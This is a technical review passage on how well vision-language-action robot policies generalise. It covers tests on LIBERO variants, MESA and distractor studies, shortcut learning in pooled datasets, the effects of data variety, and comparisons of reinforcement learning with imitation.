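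### When robustness to rewording is a bad sign

For the rewording test, Fei and colleagues had a language model rewrite the instructions, sometimes strangely. In one, a plate became "the flat surface used for holding food". OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 81.5% of rollouts, which could mean it handles unusual language well.

It could also mean that the policy makes little use of the instruction. If $\ell'$ is a rewording of $\ell$, a robust policy satisfies

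$$\pi_\theta(o_t, \ell') \approx \pi_\theta(o_t, \ell),$$

and a policy whose output doesn't depend on the instruction satisfies this perfectly. A test in which the correct action stays the same can't tell these policies apart. The experimenter also needs a test in which the new words call for a different action.

The results for the separate suites favour the explanation that policies tolerate rewording because they rely on the scene more than on the instruction. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of rollouts in LIBERO-Object, where the scene identifies the task, but in only 53.2% in LIBERO-Goal, where the policy needs the instruction to identify it. Seven of the ten policies also scored lowest in LIBERO-Goal when instructions were reworded. A policy that understood language well should have done about equally well in both suites.

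When Fei and colleagues then removed the instruction altogether, OpenVLA-OFT's success in LIBERO-Object hardly changed. They report a significant drop only in LIBERO-Long. This is hard to reconcile with the design of LIBERO-Goal, where Jiang and colleagues found that random sentences made π0.5 fail most of the time.

In the most direct test, Fei and colleagues changed the requested object. They took a scene where the recordings show the robot picking up alphabet soup and asked instead for butter or tomato sauce, both of which were present. The success rate fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the rollouts they examined, the arm carried out the original task. The same policies that looked robust to rewording therefore fail the second test of understanding, which is obeying a changed instruction.

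### Two changes at once

A robot in a new kitchen would face a different background, different light and a different camera position together. To measure how such changes combine, Fei and colleagues applied them to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs, with 2,000 trials for each condition. Let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one of them, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Dividing each rate by the sum of all four gives the shares $p_{00}$, $p_{10}$, $p_{01}$ and $p_{11}$, which say how successes would be distributed if each condition had equally many trials. The measure is the covariance between the two changes among those successes:

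$$\Delta = p_{11} - (p_{10}+p_{11})(p_{01}+p_{11}) = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}.$$

The form on the right shows that $\Delta$ is zero when the fraction of success preserved under both changes equals the product of the fractions preserved under each alone. For example, two changes that each preserve 80% of the original success rate would together preserve 64%. A negative value means the pair does more damage than this product implies.

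OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 85.75% of trials with a new background and 57.3% with a new camera position. If the success rate with neither change is taken as 97.1%, multiplying the effects of the two changes predicts a rate of about 50.6% with both. The measured rate was 37.7%, which gives $\Delta \approx -0.016$. $\Delta$ was negative for all 15 pairs of changes, and statistically significant at the 5% level for 12 of them.

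Fei and colleagues attribute the extra damage to entangled internal representations, in which one change interferes with the processing of another. A simpler mechanism could also produce extra damage. Suppose a grasp succeeds whenever the gripper lands within two centimetres of the right place, and each change moves it 1.5 centimetres in the same direction. The policy then succeeds under either change alone and fails under both, even if the network processes them separately. Whatever the cause, testing one change at a time will make a policy look more reliable than it would be where several occur together. Fei and colleagues call this a gap in compositional generalisation, but it concerns combinations of disturbances, not new combinations of known tasks.

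### Reaching for the place in the recordings

Zhou and colleagues give examples of policies that fail the tests of understanding. In one LIBERO task, the robot has to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still went to where it had been and closed on nothing. When they put a can of alphabet soup in the bottle's place, the arm picked up the soup. When they restored the bottle and replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before and picked up the dressing.

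They also found that a policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when told to do one and then the other. These are all individual cases, not measured rates, and the missing-bottle case is open to the objection that no demonstration shows a person stopping. The alphabet soup case is harder to excuse, because the image contained everything needed to see that the object was wrong.

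To measure the effect of position, Zhou and colleagues moved the target by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the target was more than 0.2 units (in the simulator's coordinates) from its usual place, while π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4 units. In the position test for LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of rollouts and the other two in none. π0 and π0.5 score within a few percentage points of each other on the original benchmark, so the harder test showed a difference between them, as well as showing that both fail when the target moves far enough.

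*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports newer scores on both LIBERO variants. The table shows success rates in per cent, including two smaller or more recent policies, SmolVLA and TurboVLA. The LIBERO-PRO figures are averages over three suites, excluding LIBERO-Long.

| Policy | Original LIBERO | Target moved (LIBERO-PRO) | Different request (LIBERO-PRO) | Object layout (LIBERO-Plus) |
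|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.8 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 72.6 |
| SmolVLA | 87.3 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 60.0 |
| TurboVLA | 97.7 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 73.2 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 11.2 | 27.3 | 74.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 24.7 | 76.9 |
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 31.7 | 29.6 | 85.8 |

TurboVLA has the best score on the original benchmark and one of the worst when the target moves. π0.5 also scores very differently on the two tests that rearrange objects, with 85.8% on object layout in LIBERO-Plus and 31.7% on moved targets in LIBERO-PRO. The layout test includes scenes in which the target stays put and only other objects are added, so a policy that relies on the target's usual place can still do well on it. LIBERO-PRO's position test, as Zhang and colleagues applied it to LIBERO-Object, swaps the target with another object, so a gripper that returns to the usual place can pick up the wrong object.

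Zhang and colleagues measured where the gripper first closed, which separates choosing a target from completing the task. They used this to compare two explanations for why an arm goes to the wrong place. The scene might trigger a familiar movement whatever the instruction, or the instruction might trigger a movement to where the named object stood in the recordings for that instruction. Both explanations predict the same destination in a moved-target test. The researchers therefore kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object, in cases where the predictions differed.

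OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA moved the arm to the location used in the scene's original task. π0, π0-FAST and, in most rollouts, π0.5 moved it to where the newly requested object had stood in training. The π models therefore do use the instruction, but largely to select a remembered location. This makes the earlier tests with replaced targets harder to interpret, because an arm that picks up the old object may be responding to the new instruction if the old object happens to stand where the new one stood in training.

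Performance also depends on how far an object is moved. In a further test in LIBERO-Goal, Zhang and colleagues moved a bowl, a packet of cream cheese and a wine bottle to new places and left their original places empty. π0.5 closed its gripper first on the moved object in all rollouts when the distance was under 20 centimetres, in 55% at 20 to 30 centimetres, and in 24% beyond 30. The figures for OpenVLA-OFT were 5%, 2.5% and zero. These percentages come from only 40, 40 and 100 rollouts, but they show that following an object's actual position, the first test of understanding, can be a matter of degree. Even within 20 centimetres, π0.5 completed only 47.5% of the tasks, although it always chose the right target.

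### Distractors that resemble the target

In LIBERO-Plus, added objects did little harm to several policies. But Fei and colleagues drew these objects from a varied set of 416, most of which would look nothing like the target. The policies might still confuse similar objects, such as two cups, even if they can tell a cup from a stapler.

In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) chose distractors based on their resemblance to the task objects. They trained ACT, the method Zhao and colleagues used for the condiment cup, on two simulated pick-and-place tasks with 100 demonstrations each. The container was fixed in one task and randomly placed in the other. Without distractors, ACT succeeded in 98.5% and 99.7% of rollouts. The team then added objects and containers that matched the real ones in colour, in shape or in neither. With one of each kind present, success fell to 39.5%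 with the fixed container and 14.0% with the randomly placed one.

They also identified the step at which each failure occurred. With three extra objects of the target's colour, the robot picked up the right object in only 39.2% of rollouts of the second task. When it did, it lifted the object 93.8% of the time, and it placed 95.5% of the lifted objects correctly. With two extra containers of the right shape, the robot picked the right object in 97.5% of rollouts, but it used the right container in only 33.9% of the rollouts in which it had picked and lifted that object. So the policy could still perform the movements, and it mostly failed by applying them to the wrong object or container.

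The same pattern appeared on a real UR3e arm. In clean scenes, ACT succeeded in 17 of 20 trials on one task and 16 of 20 on the other. With the mixed distractors, it failed every trial on both. Chavan and colleagues caution that, with a different set of objects, colour might not matter most for picking, or shape for placing.

Two attempted remedies show that to place objects well, a policy must ignore false containers while still registering the position of the real one. Pasting artificial distractors into the training images raised success in simulation to 100% on the first task but only 64.0% on the second. A second version of the policy also received a cropped picture of the object or container it needed, along with training that directed its attention there, and reached 88.5% on the second task. The first version's internal activity changed less than the second's when distractors appeared,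 but it placed objects less accurately and retained less information about where the container was.

The choice of distractors may not be the only reason these results differ from those of LIBERO-Plus. ACT learned from 100 demonstrations with no pretraining on images and text, whereas Fei and colleagues tested VLAs. But look-alikes seem to trouble VLAs as well. *TAG* (2026), a paper on steering VLAs towards the right object, identifies wrong-object grasps and near misses as the main weakness of these policies in cluttered scenes. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) tests π0 separately with three kinds of distractor: similar-looking objects of a related kind, arbitrary objects, and objects of the same category with different physical properties, such as a second spoon. A single figure for robustness to clutter would not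 show how performance differs between these conditions.

### New places, new objects and new combinations

LIBERO's variants adapt a benchmark designed for another purpose, whereas Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, built the training and test sets together. Their single-arm training set has 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks. One test suite repeats conditions from training, and four others each introduce one difference: new positions, new objects from familiar categories, objects from new categories, or new combinations of familiar steps.

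The scenes contain objects that allow several tasks. If the instruction is to put the orange in the basket, there may also be an apple and a bowl, and the simulator checks after a failed rollout whether the robot put the apple in the basket instead. Wilcox and colleagues use such checks to report a language-following rate alongside the success rate. These are the results in per cent for π0.5, the strongest of the seven methods they tested:

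| Suite | Success | Language following |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions from training | 62.8 | 87.6 |
| New positions | 68.6 | 84.5 |
| New examples of familiar objects | 55.4 | 76.9 |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 46.7 | 81.5 |
| New categories of object | 26.4 | 44.1 |

The higher score for new positions is misleading because the suites contain different tasks. When Wilcox and colleagues compared matching tasks, policies generally did worse in the new positions. In one example, policies picked a tomato over a similar-looking object when the tomato was in a familiar place. When the tomato was on the other side, every policy shown except π0.5 picked the other object. Several policies that had seen a red bell pepper in training had difficulty with a green one, and some took a mango instead.

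π0.5 completed nearly half of the tasks that required new combinations of familiar steps, so it can recombine steps at least some of the time. This is partial success on the third test of understanding, and the single failure with the bowl and the stove in LIBERO-PRO should not count as evidence that VLAs cannot recombine steps at all.

A second version of the benchmark uses two arms, and its position tests require a different arm from the one used in training. Switching arms slightly reduced most policies' performance on simple tasks, but reduced it much more on tasks involving a hinged or sliding part. A policy may therefore have learned to open something with its left arm without learning a skill that carries over to its right.

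Macaluso, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Generalization for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that even tests with new lighting, clutter and objects are too close to training. They propose making a task progressively harder along one axis, as language researchers do when they test a model on longer sequences than it saw in training. For example, a policy trained on demonstrations of stacking two or three cups might be tested on four, five and six. They report that leading VLAs fail such tests, including policies that appeared to cope with distractors. They also argue that larger models and more data do not address this problem, but the failures show only that existing policies have not solved it.

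### When the robot's own work changes the scene

During a long task, a robot's own actions can change the scene. For example, a robot may have to put a potato in a bowl and then put the bowl in a cabinet. If every recording of the second step shows an empty bowl, the policy now faces an unfamiliar image, even though the potato doesn't affect how to move the bowl. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *BOSS*, call this observation space shift. It differs from self-induced drift because it results from completing the first step correctly, not from a mistake.

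Yang and colleagues took 44 single-step tasks from LIBERO and created a version of each with one irrelevant change, such as a potato in the bowl or an open drawer. They tested OpenVLA and three smaller behaviour-cloning policies, none with a wrist camera. Success fell in 50% to 68% of the tasks, depending on the policy. In the tasks where it fell, each policy lost on average between 34% and 67% of its original success rate. OpenVLA lost 54%, which would reduce a success rate of 80% to about 37%.

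These averages exclude tasks in which success stayed the same or rose, so they overstate the effect on a typical task. Even if the potato made no difference, random variation between rollouts would lower success in some tasks, perhaps nearly half. The evidence is stronger for combined changes. When Yang and colleagues altered two or three things at once, success fell in more tasks and by larger amounts, and the average loss in affected tasks exceeded 50% for every policy.

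Yang and colleagues then had the policies carry out ten chains of three steps. If each step succeeds 80% of the time in its familiar scene, the whole chain should succeed about 51% of the time. They returned the arm to a neutral pose after each step, so that an awkward starting position could not explain any shortfall. Most chains still fell well short of the rate predicted from their separate steps.

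More varied images did not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues replayed the original movements in altered scenes to produce 57,000 demonstrations, nearly 30 times as many as before. On the altered tasks, one small policy improved from 0.25 to 0.31, OpenVLA stayed at 0.54, and the other two got worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that some networks could not fit such varied images well and that there are too many possible combinations to cover. The number of scenes a policy might leave for itself grows quickly with each step it can perform.

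### Testing the fine-tuning along with the model

Developers had fine-tuned the policies in all the LIBERO results on a small, repetitive set of demonstrations that does little to train a network to use the instruction or search for the object. When such a policy reaches for the usual place, the failure may come from the narrow fine-tuning, a limit of the underlying model, or both. Changing the scene cannot separate these causes, because every rollout uses the same finished policy.

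Some comparisons suggest that both contribute. The π models that Zhang and colleagues tested were fine-tuned on the same LIBERO demonstrations, yet π0.5 succeeded in 31.7% of moved-target rollouts and π0 in 7.5%. The difference must come from something other than the LIBERO data, such as pretraining. In MESA, π0.5 with ten demonstrations per task also did consistently better than π0 with 100. However, π0.5 had a language-following rate of 87.6% under familiar conditions in MESA but completed only 29.6% of tasks after a changed request in LIBERO-PRO. These two figures measure different things in different scenes, but they make it unlikely that π0.5 simply cannot use instructions.

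Pretraining also makes it harder to say what counts as a new situation. A position absent from the LIBERO recordings may resemble many in the far larger collection used to pretrain a VLA. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* that researchers often cannot tell how far a test departs from a policy's training data, and they propose comparing each test task directly with that data. Without such a comparison, a high score may reflect a close match in the training data, and two policies with the same score may have faced tests of very different difficulty.

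## Experiments that change what the policy is trained on

Retraining a policy on different demonstrations can show whether narrow data caused a failure. If more varied demonstrations stop the arm from reaching for the object's usual position, the original data was largely the cause. If the arm still fails, the cause may be a limit of the model or a weakness in the training method, which are easy to confuse.

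### Five objects, placed more and more freely

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, varied how much the objects moved from one demonstration to the next. A simulated arm has an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker in front of it, and receives an instruction such as "grasp the apple". At the easiest level, small jitter, each object stays within its own region of 4 by 6 centimetres, about as much variation as in LIBERO. The regions grow to 8 by 12 centimetres at medium jitter and 12 by 16 at large jitter. Under full randomisation, any object can be anywhere in an area of 35 by 50 centimetres, so its name no longer predicts its position.

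The demonstrations came from automated controllers that knew the exact position of every object, which made it easy to record up to 100,000 of them. Emukpere and colleagues fine-tuned SmolVLA separately for each level. They tested the larger π0.5 only on the two hardest levels because their computing power was limited. They ran 100 rollouts per condition and measured how often the gripper held the requested object at the end (success), how often it picked up any object at some point, and how often it finished within 5 centimetres of the requested object. The results are percentages.

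| Policy | Placement | Success | Grasped anything | Reached target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | Small jitter | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | Medium jitter | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| SmolVLA | Large jitter | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | Full randomisation | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| π0.5 | Large jitter | 10 | 11 | 60 |
| π0.5 | Full randomisation | 6 | 15 | 16 |

Another experiment tested SmolVLA on new pairings of familiar objects and regions. The training data showed each object in three of the five small regions, and the test put it in the other two. SmolVLA succeeded in 44% of rollouts with familiar pairings and in none with new ones. With new pairings, it still grasped something in 31% of rollouts, compared with 57% for familiar pairings, but it reached the requested object in only 2%, compared with 100%.

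An arm that chose among the five regions at random would have reached the right object about 20% of the time. A rate of 2% suggests that the arm systematically responds to the instruction by going to a place where the named object stood during training. Zhang and colleagues found the same behaviour in the π models on LIBERO.

### Whether the skill was robust

Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies can still grasp but can no longer choose the right object. The test with new pairings supports this, because the small regions made the movements easy and the arm still went to the wrong place. The results for freer placement fit the conclusion less well, because SmolVLA's grasping also got much worse. Its rate of grasping any object fell from 98% to 12%.

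At large jitter, SmolVLA reached the requested object in every rollout but failed to grasp anything in half of them, which is the opposite of the pattern in the paper's title. A gripper that always went to the middle of a 12-by-16-centimetre region would come within 5 centimetres of a randomly placed object only about 41% of the time, so the policy must have been responding to where the object stood within its region.

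Weak training could explain much of this. With full randomisation and a single object on the table, SmolVLA succeeded in only 15% of rollouts after 10,000 demonstrations. Adding a second object lowered this to 2%, whereas choosing between the two at random would have given 7% or 8%. Choosing the object is therefore difficult for the policy, but most rollouts failed even when there was no choice to make. π0.5 also did much worse than SmolVLA at large jitter, although it has eight times as many parameters and a higher score on LIBERO. Emukpere and colleagues trained only its action expert and froze the part that processes images, which may have stopped it from adapting to the simulator's images.

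The same doubt applies to their test of more data. With full randomisation, going from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations changed SmolVLA's success rate from 2% to 1% and π0.5's from 4% to 6%. With 100 rollouts, differences this small could be chance. Emukpere and colleagues take the result as evidence that more data does not repair grounding. However, their default training run processes 3.84 million recorded moments (30,000 batches of 128), while 100,000 demonstrations of 50 steps contain 5 million. At those settings, the policy would not have gone through the larger dataset once. The experiment used ten times as much data without more training. A stronger test would start from a policy that had already mastered the one-object task.

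### When the camera angle gives away the task

Pooling recordings from many laboratories is one way to avoid narrow data. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection of this kind, has over a million recordings from 22 types of robot. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, argue that pooling can itself create shortcuts. In a simulated scene, they told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but in recordings from different sources, so the policies probably relied more on the look of the scene than on the instruction.

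Xing and colleagues blame the limited variety within each laboratory's recordings and the large differences between recordings from different laboratories in the pooled data. Suppose one laboratory always films from the left and asks for the cup, while another always films from the right and asks for the milk carton. A policy can match every recording without using the instruction if it reaches for the cup in the left-hand view and the milk carton in the right-hand view.

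To measure how far an irrelevant feature gives away the task, they use normalised mutual information:

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}.$$

Here $u$ is what should determine the action (the object and the instruction) and $v$ is what should not (the camera view). The entropy $H$ is the amount of variety in each, in bits, and $I$ is the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The measure is 0 if the view reveals nothing about the task and 1 if each determines the other. When two equally large sets of recordings have no objects or views in common, and objects and views vary independently within each set, it equals

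$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ is the sum of the entropies of the objects and the views within the two sets.

With one object and one view per laboratory, $C = 0$ and the measure is 1. If each laboratory used two objects and two views equally often, every entropy would be one bit, so $C = 4$ and the measure would be 0.5. The policy could still identify the laboratory from the view and rule out half the objects, but it would need the instruction to choose between the remaining two.

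Overlap between the laboratories also works. Suppose each laboratory keeps its single view but also records a bowl as often as its own object. The measure then falls to 0.4. The rule "left-hand view, so reach for the cup" is wrong in half of the left-hand recordings, so training penalises it.

Xing and colleagues tried this on a real arm with two cameras. They fine-tuned π0 on two sets of recordings, each with its own view and target object. When they tested it with the views swapped, it succeeded in 20% of rollouts. After they added recordings of a third object from both views, it succeeded in 75%, and the shortcut behaviour disappeared. The new recordings also increased the amount of data, so the overlap between the two sets may not explain all of the improvement. But using an image-generating model to redraw each camera picture from the other viewpoint raised success to 55% without adding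 any new movements. Digitally swapping objects between scenes also made the shortcut behaviour less common, though the behaviour remained frequent in simulation.

More variety can also make a shortcut worse. In a LIBERO-based experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera views from two to ten but gave each task its own view, so the view identified the task. MiniVLA, a small VLA, then failed every test in which the views and tasks no longer matched. Variety can remove the shortcut only if irrelevant features vary independently of the task.

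A policy could use the instruction even when the view is equally informative. Xing and colleagues suggest that it tends not to because images differ far more between laboratories than instructions do, and networks learn large, simple differences first. They do not identify which shortcuts a policy trained on the full collection uses.

### Several tasks in one scene

If a policy can infer the task from the scene, another remedy is to record demonstrations of several tasks in the same scene. Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, created 59 new tasks from the objects already present in LIBERO scenes, each with the same starting arrangement as an original task. When $k$ tasks share a scene, a policy that ignores the instruction can complete at most one in $k$.

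Before any retraining, π0.5 completed 93.8% of rollouts on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. It did best when the new instruction named a different object (29.3%) or asked it to open a drawer (31.7%). When the instruction changed only the destination, for example from the plate to the stove, it failed in all 260 rollouts. Hou and Zhao then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent on the new tasks included in each mixture.

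| Training tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 new | 3.75 | 90 |
| 5 new, 1 original | 0 | 28 |
| 5 new, 40 original | 0 | 4 |
| 16 new | 26.2 | 6.2 |
| 16 new, 40 original | 26.2 | 27.5 |

The paper's abstract reports that the success rate rose from 0% to 90% with one task and from 0% to 28% with several. The 90% comes from ten rollouts of a policy that could succeed without using the instruction, because it had trained on only one task. Hou and Zhao attribute this result to memorisation. The 28%, or 14 successes in 50 rollouts, is better evidence of some use of language, but adding the original LIBERO tasks to the training data reduced the success rate to almost zero.

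The policy was failing on tasks it had trained on, in the scenes where it had trained, so external shift can't be the cause. Hou and Zhao see the decline as a fundamental limitation of current VLAs, but the low scores show only that a few extra tasks per scene are not enough with this training method. The training was modest, running on a single graphics card with eight examples per update and adjusting only a small set of added weights. In Hou and Zhao's own tests, the standard version of π0.5 completed 97% of rollouts in LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one scene, so a VLA can learn to tell ten instructions apart in the same scene.

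Changing the order of training may also help. *APT* (2026) describes a policy in which the part that produces actions learns to link images to movements before instructions are added. On a real robot, the policy picked up a grape in 9 of 10 trials and a bottle in 8 of 10, though it had seen neither object in training. π0.5 succeeded in 5 and 6 trials, respectively. The samples are small, but the results are another reason not to treat the performance of one fine-tuning method as the limit of what VLAs can do.

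### More places instead of more recordings

Evidence that variety helps goes back to policies that predate most VLAs. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, trained a policy on 115,000 human demonstrations and told a real robot to pick up items such as a Pepsi can. The robot succeeded in 91.7% of rollouts under familiar conditions. Its success rate fell to 88.9% with new backgrounds, 83.3% with new lighting, 80.6% with new distractors, 52.8% with a new table surface and 45.8% with a new camera angle.

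This ranking partly reflects the training data, which had many different backgrounds but only one camera angle. In simulation, where the training backgrounds were less varied, new backgrounds were harder to handle than new distractors or lighting. A change can therefore look difficult simply because the training data included nothing like it.

Xie and colleagues tested the effect of variety by spreading a fixed number of simulated demonstrations over more environments. One pick-and-place task, for example, used 2,000 demonstrations with both 5 and 100 environments. Across their tasks, the largest gap between success in familiar and altered conditions fell from 0.4 with 5 environments to below 0.1 with 100. Because the number of demonstrations stayed the same, the improvement must have come from the variety of environments.

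Recordings of other tasks also helped. Only 35% of the real robot's demonstrations came from the test setting, and the rest showed other activities, such as opening a fridge. Xie and colleagues compared a dataset recorded entirely in the test setting with an equally large mixture. Policies trained on either one did about equally well under most changes, although the mixture had far fewer examples of the tested task. The main exception was new distractors, where policies trained only on the test setting succeeded 75.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for those trained on the mixture.

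Xie and colleagues also found that most pairs of changes did no more harm than the worse of the two alone. A new table surface combined with a new background gave 55.6% success, compared with 52.8% for the surface alone, a difference of one rollout in 36. Fei and colleagues, by contrast, found that every pair of changes did more damage than the separate effects implied. They tested a policy fine-tuned on narrow LIBERO recordings, and the greater variety in Xie and colleagues' data may explain the difference. The two studies also used different measures, so their results are hard to compare precisely.

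Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how variety in the training data affects performance on real robots, using over 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 rollouts. People recorded the demonstrations with portable hand-held grippers. In one task, the robot pours water into a mug and puts the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it puts a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing the right way. Human testers gave points for each step, and a perfect rollout scored 1.

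To test how policies handle new objects, Lin and colleagues recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 objects in one environment, then trained 21 policies on different fractions of the data. Policies trained on 8 objects scored above 0.8 on unfamiliar ones, and policies trained on 32 scored above 0.9. Performance improved more slowly in a similar experiment with one object in 32 environments, so new environments were harder than new objects. In both experiments, performance roughly followed a power law, with each doubling of variety bringing a similar proportional improvement. Extra demonstrations per environment soon stopped helping, and policies trained on half the demonstrations did about as well as policies trained on all of them.

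*HubEgo-100K* (2026), a paper on first-person video for robot training, summarises experiments that varied objects and environments together. With 8, 16 and 32 environment-object pairs, performance levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations, or about 50 per pair. Lin and colleagues therefore recommended using many environments, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each. Four people collected enough data in an afternoon to train policies for folding towels and unplugging a charger. These policies succeeded about 90% of the time in new environments with new objects. Each policy performed one task and needed no instruction, so the results bear on adapting to new places and objects but not on grounding.

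Later results are mostly consistent with this. *HubEgo-100K* describes a test in which π0.5's developers varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 while keeping the number of samples fixed. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally rose with the number of locations. *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026) reports a simulated cup-stacking experiment with a diffusion policy. Adding demonstrations in the same simulated worlds brought diminishing gains, but spreading 1,000 demonstrations over more worlds, from 10 up to 1,000, steadily improved success in unfamiliar scenes. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that the variety of tasks mattered more than the number of demonstrations per task, and that varying the scenes improved robustness more than varying the skills.

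*MolmoB0T* (2026) is an exception. It used simulated training data and found that picking improved when the number of demonstrations rose from 10,000 to 50,000 in the same 5,000 environments. Adding environments while keeping the total at 50,000 demonstrations had little effect. Each environment contained several rooms, so even the smallest set was already varied, and the paper suggests that a trend might appear with fewer environments.

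### Why quantity and variety have different effects

If every demonstration is recorded in one kitchen where the cup is always to the left of the blue plate, a policy can find the cup by locating the plate. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 50 to 5,000 gives the policy a better estimate of how to move in that kitchen, but it doesn't discourage this shortcut, because the plate predicts the cup's position in every demonstration.

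Now suppose that each kitchen has its own fixed arrangement, with the cup equally likely to be on either side of the plate. The chance that the cup is on the same side in all of ten kitchens is about 1 in 500, so ten recordings, one per kitchen, would usually be enough to expose the shortcut. Once the policy has learned the movement, extra demonstrations in a familiar place therefore help less and less, while new places keep removing shortcuts. When the data already covers thousands of places, few shortcuts of this kind may be left, and more practice at the movement can matter more, which would fit the results in *MolmoB0T*.

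Varied data is also harder to fit. If the cup never moves, the policy only needs to learn one reaching movement, but if the cup can be anywhere, it has to learn how the movement depends on position. Xie and colleagues found that success in the training environments fell slightly as the number of environments grew, and suggested that larger networks might fit them better. Repetition can't explain why extra data failed to help in the multi-object experiment with full randomisation, because every extra demonstration used a new arrangement. Too little training remains a plausible explanation.

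No one can record every combination of object, place and lighting, so engineers need to know which combinations a policy can handle without training on them. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (2024) found that policies often coped with new pairings of features that had varied separately in training. This was harder when five features varied. With five varying features, the most successful way to collect data was to change one feature at a time while keeping the earlier changes, which covers many combinations with little effort. Only this strategy benefited substantially from increasing the number of demonstrations from 500 to 1,000. The researchers' project page describes large existing robot datasets as critical for handling new combinations. These results show that not every policy fails completely on new pairings, as SmolVLA did with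 object and region, but the experiments differ too much to show what caused the difference.

### Learning by trial and error

All of these experiments change the demonstrations and keep the objective of copying them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the robot instead attempts the task and receives a reward according to the result. The policy's objective becomes

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,\ell)\Big],$$

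where $\tau$ is a rollout, $R(s_t,\ell)$ the reward in situation $s_t$ under instruction $\ell$, and $\gamma$ a number, usually just below 1, that gives later rewards less weight. Behaviour cloning averages over recorded moments, whereas this average is over the policy's own rollouts. The robot therefore practises in the situations that its mistakes create, as it does in DAgger, but no expert has to label them.

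*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with RL on a simulated task, putting a named object on a plate. Both policies started from OpenVLA. For imitation, a motion-planning program supplied up to 64,000 demonstrations, and performance levelled off at about 16,000. For RL, the team first trained the model on 140 demonstrations and then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO estimates how well a rollout should go from each situation, makes actions more likely when they lead to better results than expected, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. The robot received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. The success rates below are in per cent, and the imitation results are for the policy trained on 16,000 demonstrations.

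| Condition | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1 | 93.8 |
| New table | 71.9 | 84.4 |
| Strong image noise | 50.5 | 66.7 |
| New object | 45.3 | 71.4 |
| Reworded instruction | 67.2 | 89.1 |
| Two familiar objects to choose from | 61.5 | 75.0 |
| Two new objects to choose from | 29.7 | 57.8 |
| Object and plate in new positions | 56.8 | 80.7 |
| New starting pose | 33.9 | 79.7 |
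| Object moved during the rollout | 28.6 | 74.5 |

The RL policy succeeded more often even under training conditions, so the share of its original success rate that each policy kept is more informative than the raw rates. With a new table, both kept about 90%. With a new starting pose, the imitation policy kept 43% and the RL policy 85%. When the object moved during the rollout, they kept 37% and 79%. Liu and colleagues observed that the imitation policy carried on despite position errors, while the RL policy recovered from failed grasps. During training, the RL policy had moved the arm through a wider range of positions and angles than the motion planner's efficient paths covered.

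The amount of experience does not fully explain RL's advantage over imitation. RL overtook imitation on new objects and tables after about 0.4 million steps of practice, and 16,000 demonstrations contain roughly 0.3 million steps. But the motion planner's demonstrations contained no recoveries, so a fairer test of imitation would include some. The results show an advantage over narrow demonstrations, but not how RL would compare with DAgger or with varied human recordings.

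The imitation results also strengthen the doubts about the multi-object picking experiment. Liu and colleagues used the same simulation software and random object positions, and trained with only one object on the table. When their imitation policy had to choose between two familiar objects, it succeeded in 61.5% of rollouts, compared with about 39% expected from choosing at random. A VLA trained only on demonstrations can therefore use an instruction to select an object whose position it could not have memorised, at least when there are two to choose from.

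Practice takes a lot of resources and can go wrong. *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports that standard PPO was unstable and collapsed on about half of the simulated tasks. Adding an imitation objective, with a set of examples that began with ten demonstrations, gave an average success rate of 93%, compared with 89% for imitating 100 demonstrations. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) seeks a similar combination because online practice takes far more resources than training on recordings. Liu and colleagues' experiments were entirely in simulation, where failed grasps cause no damage and a program can reset the table.

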